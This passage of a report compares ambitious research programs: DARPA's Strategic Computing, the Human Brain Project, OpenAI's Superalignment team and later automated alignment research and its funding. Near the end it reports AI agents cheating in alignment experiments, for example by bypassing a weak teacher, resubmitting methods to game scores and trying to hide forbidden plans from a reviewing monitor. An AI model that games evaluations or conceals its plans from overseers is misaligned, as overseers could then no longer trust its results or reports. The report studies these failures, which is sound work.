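The general expert system was the part of the program most like the Fifth Generation. Expert systems apply rules that programmers collect from human specialists, and Kahn's software layer depended on one that would work for any subject. Contractors built pieces that could link rules together or reason about uncertain facts, but never managed to combine them into a single general program. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, cut AI funding and put more money into parallel machines, which were doing well.

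Speech recognition went much better. Each year DARPA gave all the teams the same recorded samples and compared their accuracy. By the fall of 1989 the Sphinx system could recognize a thousand-word vocabulary from speakers not in its training data, with 94 percent accuracy and in nearly real time. Sphinx estimated from recordings how likely each sound was, so its designers did not have to write every pronunciation rule. DARPA had funded both approaches, and comparing them was probably more useful than either result alone.

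Narrow planning software also succeeded. A system called DART cut the time needed to plan a large military deployment from days or weeks to hours, and the Army used it to move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART was worth at least as much in the Gulf War as everything the program had spent on AI, but they give no calculation.

The program gradually came to focus on its parallel computers. Stephen Squires, who managed them, wanted a machine that could do a trillion operations a second, and by 1990 he was steering the work toward scientific calculation instead of machine intelligence. In 1993 the GAO complained that DARPA had overemphasized hardware while the software was still too primitive to make the machines useful. Thinking Machines, the best-known company that DARPA supported, filed for bankruptcy the following year. About 90 percent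 of its computers had gone to federal agencies or defense contractors, according to *Computer technology*, John Alic's 2003 review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology.

Alic thought it would be misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, since it had so many different goals and military technology can take 20 years to come into use. Roland and Shiman say it failed as a coordinated attempt at machine intelligence, but DARPA probably spent the money as well as any government research program did. Like the cancer researchers, they contrast their subject with Apollo, because DARPA's managers were trying to connect parts that nobody had yet invented.

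Roland and Shiman had better evidence than an outsider could normally get, but it was incomplete. DARPA commissioned their history of Strategic Computing, then withdrew its support before they had finished, and never gave them full access to its files. In 1992, MITI brought in foreign scientists to evaluate the Fifth Generation, and ICOT published their evaluations. DARPA let Strategic Computing lapse in June 1993 without a public review, and Congress did not ask for one. Roland and Shiman want Congress to require such a review whenever it pays for a project on this scale.

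## The Human Brain Project

In a 2009 TED talk, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a supercomputer could simulate the human brain's 86 billion neurons and the 100 trillion synapses, or connections, between them. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. He suggested that the simulation might be conscious and promised to send a hologram to talk to the audience. In January 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project (HBP) for one of its first two "flagship" awards, each nominally worth €1 billion over ten years. The project ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and did not simulate a human brain.

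Markram hoped to need less theory than Japan's Fifth Generation planners, who had started from a theory of how intelligence works. He reasoned that if engineers copied the brain's parts and connections accurately enough, the copy should behave like a brain, and scientists could then study it to find out why.

### What a cell-by-cell simulation needs

A simulated neuron can be as simple as one number, its voltage, which the program updates thousands of times for each second of simulated time:

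new voltage = old voltage − leak + sum of (*w* × *s*)

The leak pulls the voltage back toward its resting level. The sum runs over every neuron that connects to this one. For each, *s* is 1 if it has just fired and 0 if it hasn't, and *w* is the strength of its synapse, positive if the synapse excites this neuron and negative if it inhibits it. When the voltage passes a threshold, this neuron fires. Markram's models were much more detailed and followed the voltage along each branch of a cell, but they needed the same four kinds of information.

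| Information | What it tells the program | What scientists had in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Which neurons connect to which | A complete map only for a roundworm with 302 neurons |
| Synapse strengths | The value of each *w* | Samples, mostly from slices of rodent brain |
| Cell types | How each neuron responds to its inputs | No complete list for any mammal |
| Learning rules | How each *w* changes with experience | Rules for some synapses, mostly in slices |

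Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986. They had cut worms into thousands of slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced the fibers by hand. By 2013 no one had yet convincingly simulated the worm's behavior, partly because the diagram does not show how strong each synapse is.

Markram was an expert on synapse strengths. In 1994 he became the first person to record from two living neurons at once with fine glass pipettes, and he used the method to study how synapses strengthen and weaken. Many synapses get stronger if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weaker if it fires just after. But the method works on only a few cells at a time. At one synapse a second, measuring every synapse in a human brain would take about three million years.

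He planned to estimate the details of the brain that nobody could measure. In 2005 he had started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, Switzerland, with an IBM supercomputer, to simulate a small column of rat cortex, the brain's outer layer. His team measured a sample of cells and looked for general rules, such as how often a fiber passing close to a certain type of cell forms a synapse with it. The program then used these rules to fill in the rest of the wiring.

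According to Haueis and Slaby's *Brain in the Shell*, the HBP claimed in its planning documents that earlier research had already produced most of the data needed to understand the brain from genes to cognition. Most neuroscientists disagreed. In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, Frégnac and Laurent (2014) pointed out that nobody had a detailed map of the connections between neurons to guide the simulations. Worse, in their view, nobody had stated a biological hypothesis for the simulations to test. Other critics said that even a perfect copy of the brain might explain little, just as copying a computer atom by atom would not explain its software.

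Computing power was a smaller obstacle. In August 2013, Japanese and German researchers simulated 1.7 billion simple neurons and about 10 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer, which took 40 minutes to compute one second of activity. They connected the neurons at random because no real wiring diagram of that size existed.

### A flagship for European industry

The European Commission began planning the flagships in 2009 because it feared Europe was falling behind the United States in computing. It wanted projects that would help industry as well as science. Christoph Ebell, who became the HBP's executive director during the later crisis, told Scientific American that Markram "told them exactly what they wanted to hear". He also said that applicants and officials kept encouraging each other to make the promises more exciting.

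A jury of 25, including at least one neuroscientist, chose the Human Brain Project and one other winner from six finalists. The Commission never published the jurors' names, saying it wanted to protect them. The other winner was a project to develop graphene, a very thin and strong form of carbon. It caused little controversy, probably because its leaders shared control widely and only had to find ways to make and sell a material that already existed.

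The HBP's written proposal was more cautious than Markram's talks. It proposed to build a shared computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", as quoted in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, the Commission's final evaluation (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). The infrastructure had a much larger role in the proposal than in what the public heard. But the simulation goal was not just Markram's exaggeration. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the HBP, doubts that the project would have won funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

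The Commission also planned to pay only about half of the €1 billion. Scientists who wanted to join were supposed to raise the rest from national governments and other funders, and the HBP's managers would then decide whether to accept them.

### Cutting cognitive neuroscience

Markram and two colleagues ran the project as its executive committee. In the spring of 2014, months after the launch, they cut cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and decision-making, from their plan for the second phase. The plan also ended research on monkeys and limited experiments mostly to human brain imaging and atlases. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading French neuroscientist who ran the cognitive part, withdrew on 30 May, and all 18 of its lead scientists resigned.

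On 7 July, 154 scientists sent the Commission an open letter, which Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* described the same week. They wanted an open review of the second phase by publicly named reviewers. Otherwise, they said, the Commission should give the money to the European Research Council, which funds scientists' own proposals. They also threatened not to apply for the national grants the HBP was counting on. More than 800 scientists eventually signed.

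Markram called the charge of secrecy "entirely groundless" and said the critics were a minority of the project's members. Karlheinz Meier, a physicist who ran the HBP's computing section, suggested that biologists were less used to projects of this size. The people in his section were happy, as were many others working on computers.

Richard Frackowiak, one of the three executives, called the project "a CERN for the brain", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Frégnac and Laurent thought the comparison hurt his case, because physicists at CERN share large instruments to test careful hypotheses, and the HBP had neither. Supporters also said that biologists had at first opposed the Human Genome Project. But that project's leaders knew what they had to produce, the sequence of human DNA, and could measure how much of it they had finished. The HBP had no such way to measure its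 progress toward understanding the brain.

### The mediators and the end of the executive

In September 2014 the HBP's board of directors agreed to mediation. Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research center in Germany chaired the committee, which had 27 members from inside and outside the project. All but two sided with the critics on almost every point. The committee's 53-page report came out in March 2015.

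The mediators found that Markram and his two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, and that their own research groups received some of it. Markram also sat on all the boards that were supposed to advise him. Peter Dayan, a mediator from University College London, said he could not remember a project of this size that was so badly run.

The mediators called the project "visionary" but "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain", according to PsyPost's *After years of conflict, huge project could help scientists decipher the brain*. They wanted its leaders to work on fewer things, set concrete goals achievable in the time available, and build several smaller, complementary models instead of one giant simulation. They also wanted the HBP to bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience, award part of its budget through open competitions, and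 describe its aims honestly. Research Professional News reported that the mediators also saw financial problems, because EU funding had shrunk while the goals had grown, and national agencies were reluctant to join.

The Commission had published its own review earlier that month. Its reviewers told the HBP to "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations", according to The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*. The Human Brain Project (2015) described the review as positive in slides for its funders that September.

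The board voted to disband the three-person executive on 26 February 2015, before the mediators' final report, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project*. A 22-member board took over. Markram later blamed scientists who "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

Andreas Herz, another mediator, thought the real fault was the way the EU made decisions. Better rules would have stopped three men from funding their own groups and might have kept Dehaene's team in the project. But they would not have helped anyone simulate a human brain by 2023, because nobody had the necessary measurements.

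### From one simulation to shared tools

The HBP now concentrated on computing tools that other neuroscientists could use. In 2016 it opened six online platforms for areas such as brain simulation, medical data and robotics. They worked separately at first, but during the last phase, from 2020, engineers combined them into one system called EBRAINS. Research groups had to reapply for money about every two years. Some reorganized around specific problems, such as how the brain guides the hand, instead of disciplines.

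Pipa and colleagues count more than 3,000 publications, 12 granted patents and 12 start-up companies from the project, which involved 155 institutions in 19 countries. Most of its main products grew out of earlier work.

| Product | What the project delivered | What existed before October 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain atlas | More than 200 maps of brain areas | BigBrain, a very detailed 3D model of one brain |
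| Epilepsy models | A trial with 356 patients | The Virtual Brain, the simulation software |
| Brain-like computers | Two machines open to outside researchers, and successors to both | Both original machines |
| EBRAINS | About 160 tools and 8,475 users by September 2023 | Separate tools and databases |

To make the atlas, researchers cut donated brains into sections 20 micrometers thick, stained the cell bodies and looked for borders where the arrangement of cells changed. They repeated this for several brains. Because brains differ, the atlas gives the probability that a given point belongs to each area. Scientists used it to identify six previously undescribed areas in the front of the brain. The atlas is useful, but it doesn't show how neurons are connected.

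The epilepsy models may be the project's first products to help patients. When drugs don't work, a surgeon may be able to remove the part of the brain where seizures start, if doctors can find it. Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille uses scans of the patient's brain to model it as a set of regions linked by nerve fibers. Equations describe how a seizure begins and ends in each region. A program then adjusts how prone each region is to seizures until the simulated seizures match recordings from electrodes inside the patient's brain. The regions most prone to seizures are the likely source.

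These models represent whole brain regions rather than individual cells, so the project's best clinical result came from giving up the level of detail that Markram had promised. Jirsa's trial, EPINOV, began in 2019 at 11 or 13 French hospitals (sources differ) and tests whether the models make surgery more successful. Pipa and colleagues write that the trial "validated" the approach, but in the next sentence they say its results are still to come.

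The two machines copy some features of the brain in hardware. A supercomputer can take minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network, which makes it hard to study learning that takes hours or days. SpiNNaker, built in Manchester, has a very large number of small processors that exchange signals like those between neurons, and runs at the brain's speed. BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg, uses electronic circuits that behave like neurons and run about 10,000 times faster than real ones. The HBP paid for most of the software that let outsiders use the machines.

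Some products did much worse. Few people used the HBP's first platform for sharing patient data. Groups working on brain-inspired AI split into small teams, and few of their programs reached EBRAINS.

### How much the EU paid

The HBP almost certainly cost €607 million in total, of which the EU paid €406 million. These figures come from Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, reprinted from Nature in 2023. Pipa and colleagues say instead that the project received €607 million in EU funding. But the project's closing announcement, carried in the World Federation of Neurology's *Among the project’s highlight achievements are a three-dimensional, digital atlas* (2023), calls €607 million the "total budget", and Frégnac and Laurent reported in 2014 that the Commission would give the core project about €430 million.

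So the Commission paid nearly what it had planned, and most of the shortfall from €1 billion was money others were supposed to contribute. If the Commission had given its €406 million to the European Research Council, as the letter's signatories suggested, that money could have funded about 200 laboratories for five years each, at roughly €2 million per grant. Nobody knows what those laboratories would have found, but the project's critics mostly had this alternative in mind.

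### A strong grade on revised aims

EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* rightly calls the 2024 assessment by Pipa and colleagues "strongly positive". They conclude that the HBP made a significant contribution to understanding the brain, set up a new kind of digital neuroscience and left behind a lasting infrastructure. The HBP exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it.

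Fred Wolf, a theoretical neuroscientist in Göttingen who left the project after signing the letter, said he would expect a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and hadn't seen one. Frégnac, who had remained a member, told Nature, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was never involved in the project, said it had no list of reasonable questions to answer, only the goal of understanding the brain.

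Their disagreement is smaller than it looks. Pipa and colleagues found "no major breakthroughs" in the project's early work on cognition. They say that its whole-brain models cannot yet represent thinking and that nobody fully understands the human brain. They still gave the project high marks because they graded it mainly on its objective of building a computing infrastructure, which no longer included the hope of eventually emulating the brain's abilities.

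The evaluation was also less independent than it sounds. The Commission, which had chosen and funded the project, appointed the five panel members, all of whom had taken part in earlier reviews of the project. The panel lists interviews with the project's leaders but none with its critics. It does acknowledge that the count of EBRAINS users may mislead, because it does not separate out people who logged in only once.

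Changing the goal was still the right decision in 2015. The original goal was out of reach, and pursuing it for eight more years would have wasted most of the money. NIF's managers similarly emphasized its weapons work after it failed to ignite. A new goal is a fair basis for judging what managers did after they adopted it, but not for judging whether officials should have believed the promise that won the award. The final evaluation hardly discussed that question. By 2023, Thomas Skordas of the Commission was praising the HBP for believing in big data and supercomputers when hardly anyone else did.

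### Programs that measured first

President Obama announced the American BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, six months before the HBP began. Many neuroscientists disliked it too, and feared it would take money from other research. The NIH responded by letting a panel of 15 scientists decide what the program should do after a year of public workshops. The panel chose to develop better tools for recording, mapping and stimulating brain cells, and laboratories competed for NIH grants to build these tools.

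This program and others like it produced much of what the HBP had lacked. In 2023, NIH-funded teams published a catalog of cell types across the whole mouse brain, with about 5,300 groups of cells, and a first draft of a human catalog, with more than 3,000.

In October 2024 an international group called FlyWire published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The images came from an earlier project at a privately funded institute in Virginia. A computer program traced the fibers, and hundreds of scientists and volunteers corrected its mistakes.

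The mouse map of April 2025 covers only about one cubic millimeter of the visual cortex. Scientists in Texas recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. Others then cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, imaged them and traced more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. An American intelligence research agency had started the program in the hope of finding better methods for machine learning, but the map is a much clearer result than anything the program contributed to AI.

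With both the recordings and the wiring, researchers could test the kind of rule Markram had wanted to use. They found that neurons that respond to similar images are more likely to connect than expected from how close their fibers are. A program that filled in the wiring from cell shapes alone would miss this.

The fly map also partly supported Markram. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues put its wiring into a model much like the voltage equation above. They set each connection's strength by counting its synapses and predicted from the images whether it excited or inhibited. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons help the fly start feeding. So biologists can learn something from a simulation built from the bottom up, once somebody has measured the wiring.

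The comparison is not entirely fair to the HBP. By 2023 the NIH had spent more than $3 billion on the BRAIN Initiative, several times the HBP's budget. The wiring maps also depended on image-recognition software that barely existed in 2013, so European scientists could not have made them then, whatever their goal. But the Americans did not promise a finished brain by a set date. John Ngai, who directs the initiative, said that big science doesn't always have to be a moonshot, "especially when the steps toward major goals are uncertain." The initiative's record is good evidence for that view, even though its yearly budget has fallen by about half since 2023.

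### Brain simulation and EBRAINS in 2026

Nobody has simulated a human brain from measured wiring, and nobody is close. In 2024, scientists at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimeter of human cortex, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, so imaging it at the same resolution would take more than a trillion gigabytes.

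Simulations of the brain have grown faster than maps of its wiring. In November 2025 American and Japanese researchers reported using Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. They had to estimate most of the wiring. The Blue Brain Project ended in December 2024 without simulating a whole mouse brain, and Markram has since helped found a nonprofit institute to continue the work.

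EBRAINS has more than 10,000 users, but its funding is uncertain. In March 2023 the Commission rejected its application for €38 million, then approved a second application in January 2024. That grant lasts only until 2026. Even if all of it went to running the platform, it would provide about €13 million a year, compared with roughly €60 million a year for the HBP. EBRAINS is on the EU's official list of priority research facilities, which helps it ask member countries for support but does not guarantee any money. Pipa and colleagues also urged it to find private investors and make its tools easier to use.

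## OpenAI's Superalignment team

Unlike the Human Brain Project, which received its ten years and most of the EU money it expected, OpenAI's Superalignment team received neither the time nor, by most accounts, the resources it was promised. OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023, gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), and pledged it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months.

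### A four-year deadline

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that nobody knew how to control it. They called for "scientific and technical breakthroughs" and set a deadline of July 2027 for solving alignment.

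The team worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers use to train systems like ChatGPT. People compare a model's answers, and the developers train the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, a human reviewer may be unable to tell whether the code is safe.

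Sutskever and Leike said success was not guaranteed, but they were optimistic because some ideas had worked in early experiments, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. They considered alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited experts who had never worked on it to apply. They added in a footnote that solving the problem would include convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that they had solved it. That is a reasonable test, but nobody can say in advance how much evidence would convince those researchers.

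OpenAI's computing pledge was vague. In one sentence of the announcement, the company pledged the 20 percent to "this effort", apparently meaning the team. In another, it pledged the 20 percent over four years to the whole problem of superintelligence alignment, to which many teams would contribute. OpenAI did not say how much computing power it had. The pledge covered only what the company had secured by July 2023, so if its computing power later grew fivefold, the pledge would come to 4 percent of the new total.

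### Build a researcher, then scale it up

The team wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. That system would help align a more capable one, which would help align the next. AXRP's July 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* introduces the plan as building a trustworthy human-level researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem.

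So the team had to align the automated researcher before it could rely on it. The announcement divided this work into three parts:

1. Train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge. Other AI systems would help people evaluate its work, and researchers would study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't.
2. Check the result by searching automatically for bad behavior, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
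3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them.

The plan is attractive because the AI progress that creates the alignment problem would also supply automated researchers to solve it. But a flawed automated researcher could approve a flawed successor, and by then people might no longer understand the work well enough to notice.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

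The team's main experiment addressed how to train a model on work its supervisors can't judge. No superhuman model existed to test, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superintelligence.

They first trained the small model on questions with correct answers. It then answered new questions, making plenty of mistakes, and they trained the large model on those answers. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They scored each result by how much of the gap it closed:

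share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 percent of questions right and the ceiling is 90 percent, a student that gets 75 percent has recovered half the gap. A student that copies every one of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, has recovered none of it.

A student model might beat its teacher because it has already learned more. If a large model can write complicated code, it has probably also learned some ability to tell whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher then only has to show it which question to answer.

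Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model had taken about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | About half, with a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as student | Nearly 80% |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were closer in size | Better results from training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
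| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Roughly 10 to 20 points more, from first training on the text of the conversations |

Burns and colleagues got the improvement on language questions by adding a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. Ordinary training penalizes the student whenever it disagrees with its supervisor. With the added term, the large models copied fewer of its mistakes.

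No method worked on every task. The confidence term slightly hurt smaller students. Training a chain of models helped in chess, but it did little for language questions and nothing for predicting preferences. Predicting preferences matters most in practice and is the closest of these tasks to real alignment work, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots on human feedback. Burns and colleagues concluded that simply continuing with human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

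The team also explained why its setup might be too easy. A future model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, so it might give that answer instead of the true one. GPT-4 had no such practice at imitating a small model. It had also read human discussions of many of the test subjects, whereas no one has written down superhuman knowledge for a future model to read. The student models had no reason to mislead their supervisors, so the experiment could not show what happens when a model has one.

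It was still a good experiment for a young field. It turned a vague worry into a number that other researchers could try to improve with small models and little money. But it was a proof of concept, and Burns and colleagues claimed no more than that.

### The missing computing power

In November 2023, a month before the paper came out, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever voted to fire him and told him the news. Most of the staff revolted, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that Sutskever never came back to work and took no further part in directing the team.

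OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike's followed within hours (Hetzner, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, 2024). On 17 May, Leike wrote in a series of posts that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, sometimes struggling for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that week and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its research, a change it had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

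Kahn spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and they all said it never got close to 20 percent. It received a much smaller share of the company's regular quarterly budget, and managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five of them said the shortage got worse after the November crisis, when the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for it. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

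These people were anonymous, and people who leave a company in a dispute may blame its managers too readily. But Leike made the main complaint publicly under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment. In 2026 a New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

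Even that figure doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Without a schedule, the promise was almost impossible to break before the last year, and OpenAI closed the team during the first year.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes. They described an approach based on rigorously testing the models OpenAI was building. Holmes defended the change in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. There is a real case for moving alignment researchers closer to the people who train new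 models, where they can try their ideas on the systems that matter. But OpenAI created the team because it expected methods that work on today's models to fail on much smarter ones, and testing today's models does not address that problem.

The case is weak evidence about whether a crash program can solve alignment, because OpenAI never really ran one. It gave the team less than a quarter of the promised time and probably a small fraction of the promised computing power, and the difficulty of the science doesn't explain either shortfall. The case is much better evidence about commitment. The pledge had no fixed amount or yearly schedule, and no outsider could check it. The team also had to compete with OpenAI's products for chips. In 1980, Congress similarly set a date for fusion power without appropriating the money, but anyone could see that shortfall in the federal budget.

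The research continued elsewhere. By August 2024, at least five of the weak-to-strong paper's 12 authors had left OpenAI, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whose departures Fortune (2024) reported. Kirchner joined Anthropic, a rival, where he has since worked on automated alignment researchers.

### Automated alignment researchers in 2026

Anthropic first gave its AI agents the Superalignment team's problem of training a strong model with a weak one. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days improving known methods and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap between the two models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and recovered 97 percent, for about $18,000.

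The result was impressive, but the models were far smaller than GPT-4. The best method also worked on mathematics, where it recovered 94 percent, and less well on coding, where it recovered 47 percent. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents cheated. One found that the most common answer to each math problem was usually right, so it bypassed the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. Anthropic disqualified these entries. It also acknowledged that it had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, because success can be measured with a single number.

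The larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), came in August. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), giving in to jailbreaks, and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

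Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agent never saw the test questions. Another AI system read its code first and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

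Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not win by doing well on only one test. They also threw out methods that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

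Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved the models' results on a test the agents did not know about and in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

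The comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. In Anthropic's most striking comparison, on deception, the agents reached 85 percent and the people 20 percent, but the human figure is an average of six researchers' proposals. Anthropic says Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not direct and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

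Cost is probably the agents' clearest advantage. Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so a full run of five costs at most $960, plus the chips. The study paid researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200 and produces one untested idea.

Most of the agents' findings refined published work. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on an existing technique. Such refinement is useful when researchers already know what failure they are looking for, have a test for it, and only need to find the method that works best.

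### How close this is to the plan

The most direct test of OpenAI's plan was an early trial in which a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. This closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after full training.

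The trial was easier than it sounds because the two models were nearly equal. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. GPT-2 and GPT-4 are much further apart, and OpenAI's plan depended on crossing even wider gaps or a long series of small ones. The 65 percent figure also comes from the same simulated conversations that Sonnet was trying to improve on. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through the extensive training on other tasks that a commercial model receives.

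Their agents also cheated occasionally. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an earlier method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, the agent tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the study's reported methods came from these attempts. The agents often wrote down what they were doing, which made them easier to catch, but a more capable agent might not do so.

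In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues say they think the greater danger is honest error. They set aside cases where an AI researcher sabotages the work or is known to have found no solution. They worry that the research will look convincing but contain mistakes that neither people nor agents notice, leading developers to release a misaligned system they believe is safe. Much of alignment research consists of judgments that no test can score, so a person has to decide whether the agent's argument is right. Physicists at the National Ignition Facility also trusted their simulations too much, but the first shots revealed the error with little harm done.

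Chen and colleagues mostly agree. They limit their claim to failures that researchers can already measure, and note that agents have nothing to work on when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test. Some failures may also appear only when a model works for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. By late 2026, then, half of the plan existed in a narrow form, because AI agents could do alignment research faster and more cheaply than people when a test could score the result. The other half, an agent that people can trust on questions they can't check, did not yet exist. Singh (2026) writes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that researchers still have no general way to guarantee how an advanced AI system will behave in unfamiliar situations.

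### Money for alignment

The largest grant for this work since Superalignment went to Resolution, a nonprofit. In July 2026, Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose head called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). Of that, $108 million is firm, and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs.

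| Recipient | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional |
| FAR.AI, a research nonprofit | Several funders, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences | Over $30 million in commitments in 2025 |
| The Alignment Project | UK government and partners | £15 million |
| The Alignment Project | OpenAI | $7.5 million |

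The FAR.AI figure comes from *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The UK government's *The Alignment Project* describes a global fund open to researchers in any country, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces the company's contribution. Despite calls for a state-run program, this public fund is much smaller than earlier crash programs. The cancer virus program spent more than twice as much in 1972 alone, before adjusting for inflation.

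Resolution also wants to use AI agents, but on theory as well as experiments. Its founders argue that AI can now make progress on theoretical questions, and that theoretical work can be checked in more ways than work that aims to raise a test score. Unlike Superalignment, Resolution has set no date. It promises to make progress or to find evidence of why alignment is hard, which is a more honest goal for an open problem. It plans no large training runs, so it needs far less computing power than a company like OpenAI.

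Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded in June 2024, has reportedly raised $8 billion, 50 times Resolution's grant. But it intends to build superintelligence as well as make it safe, and the total does not show how much goes to alignment. Resolution hopes for a wave of donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public.

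## What the cases share and where they differ

None of the eight programs met its deadline, although OpenAI closed its Superalignment team more than three years before its deadline. In the last column of this table, "never" means the deadline has passed and nobody has reached the goal using the program's approach.

| Program | Promise | Deadline | Unknown at the start | Money promised and received | Result | How late |
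|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Act (1971) | Conquer cancer | 1976, in popular hope | What causes most cancers | Advisers wanted at least $800 million a year by 1976; Congress voted $762 million | Death rate rose until 1991, then fell 34% by 2023 | Never |
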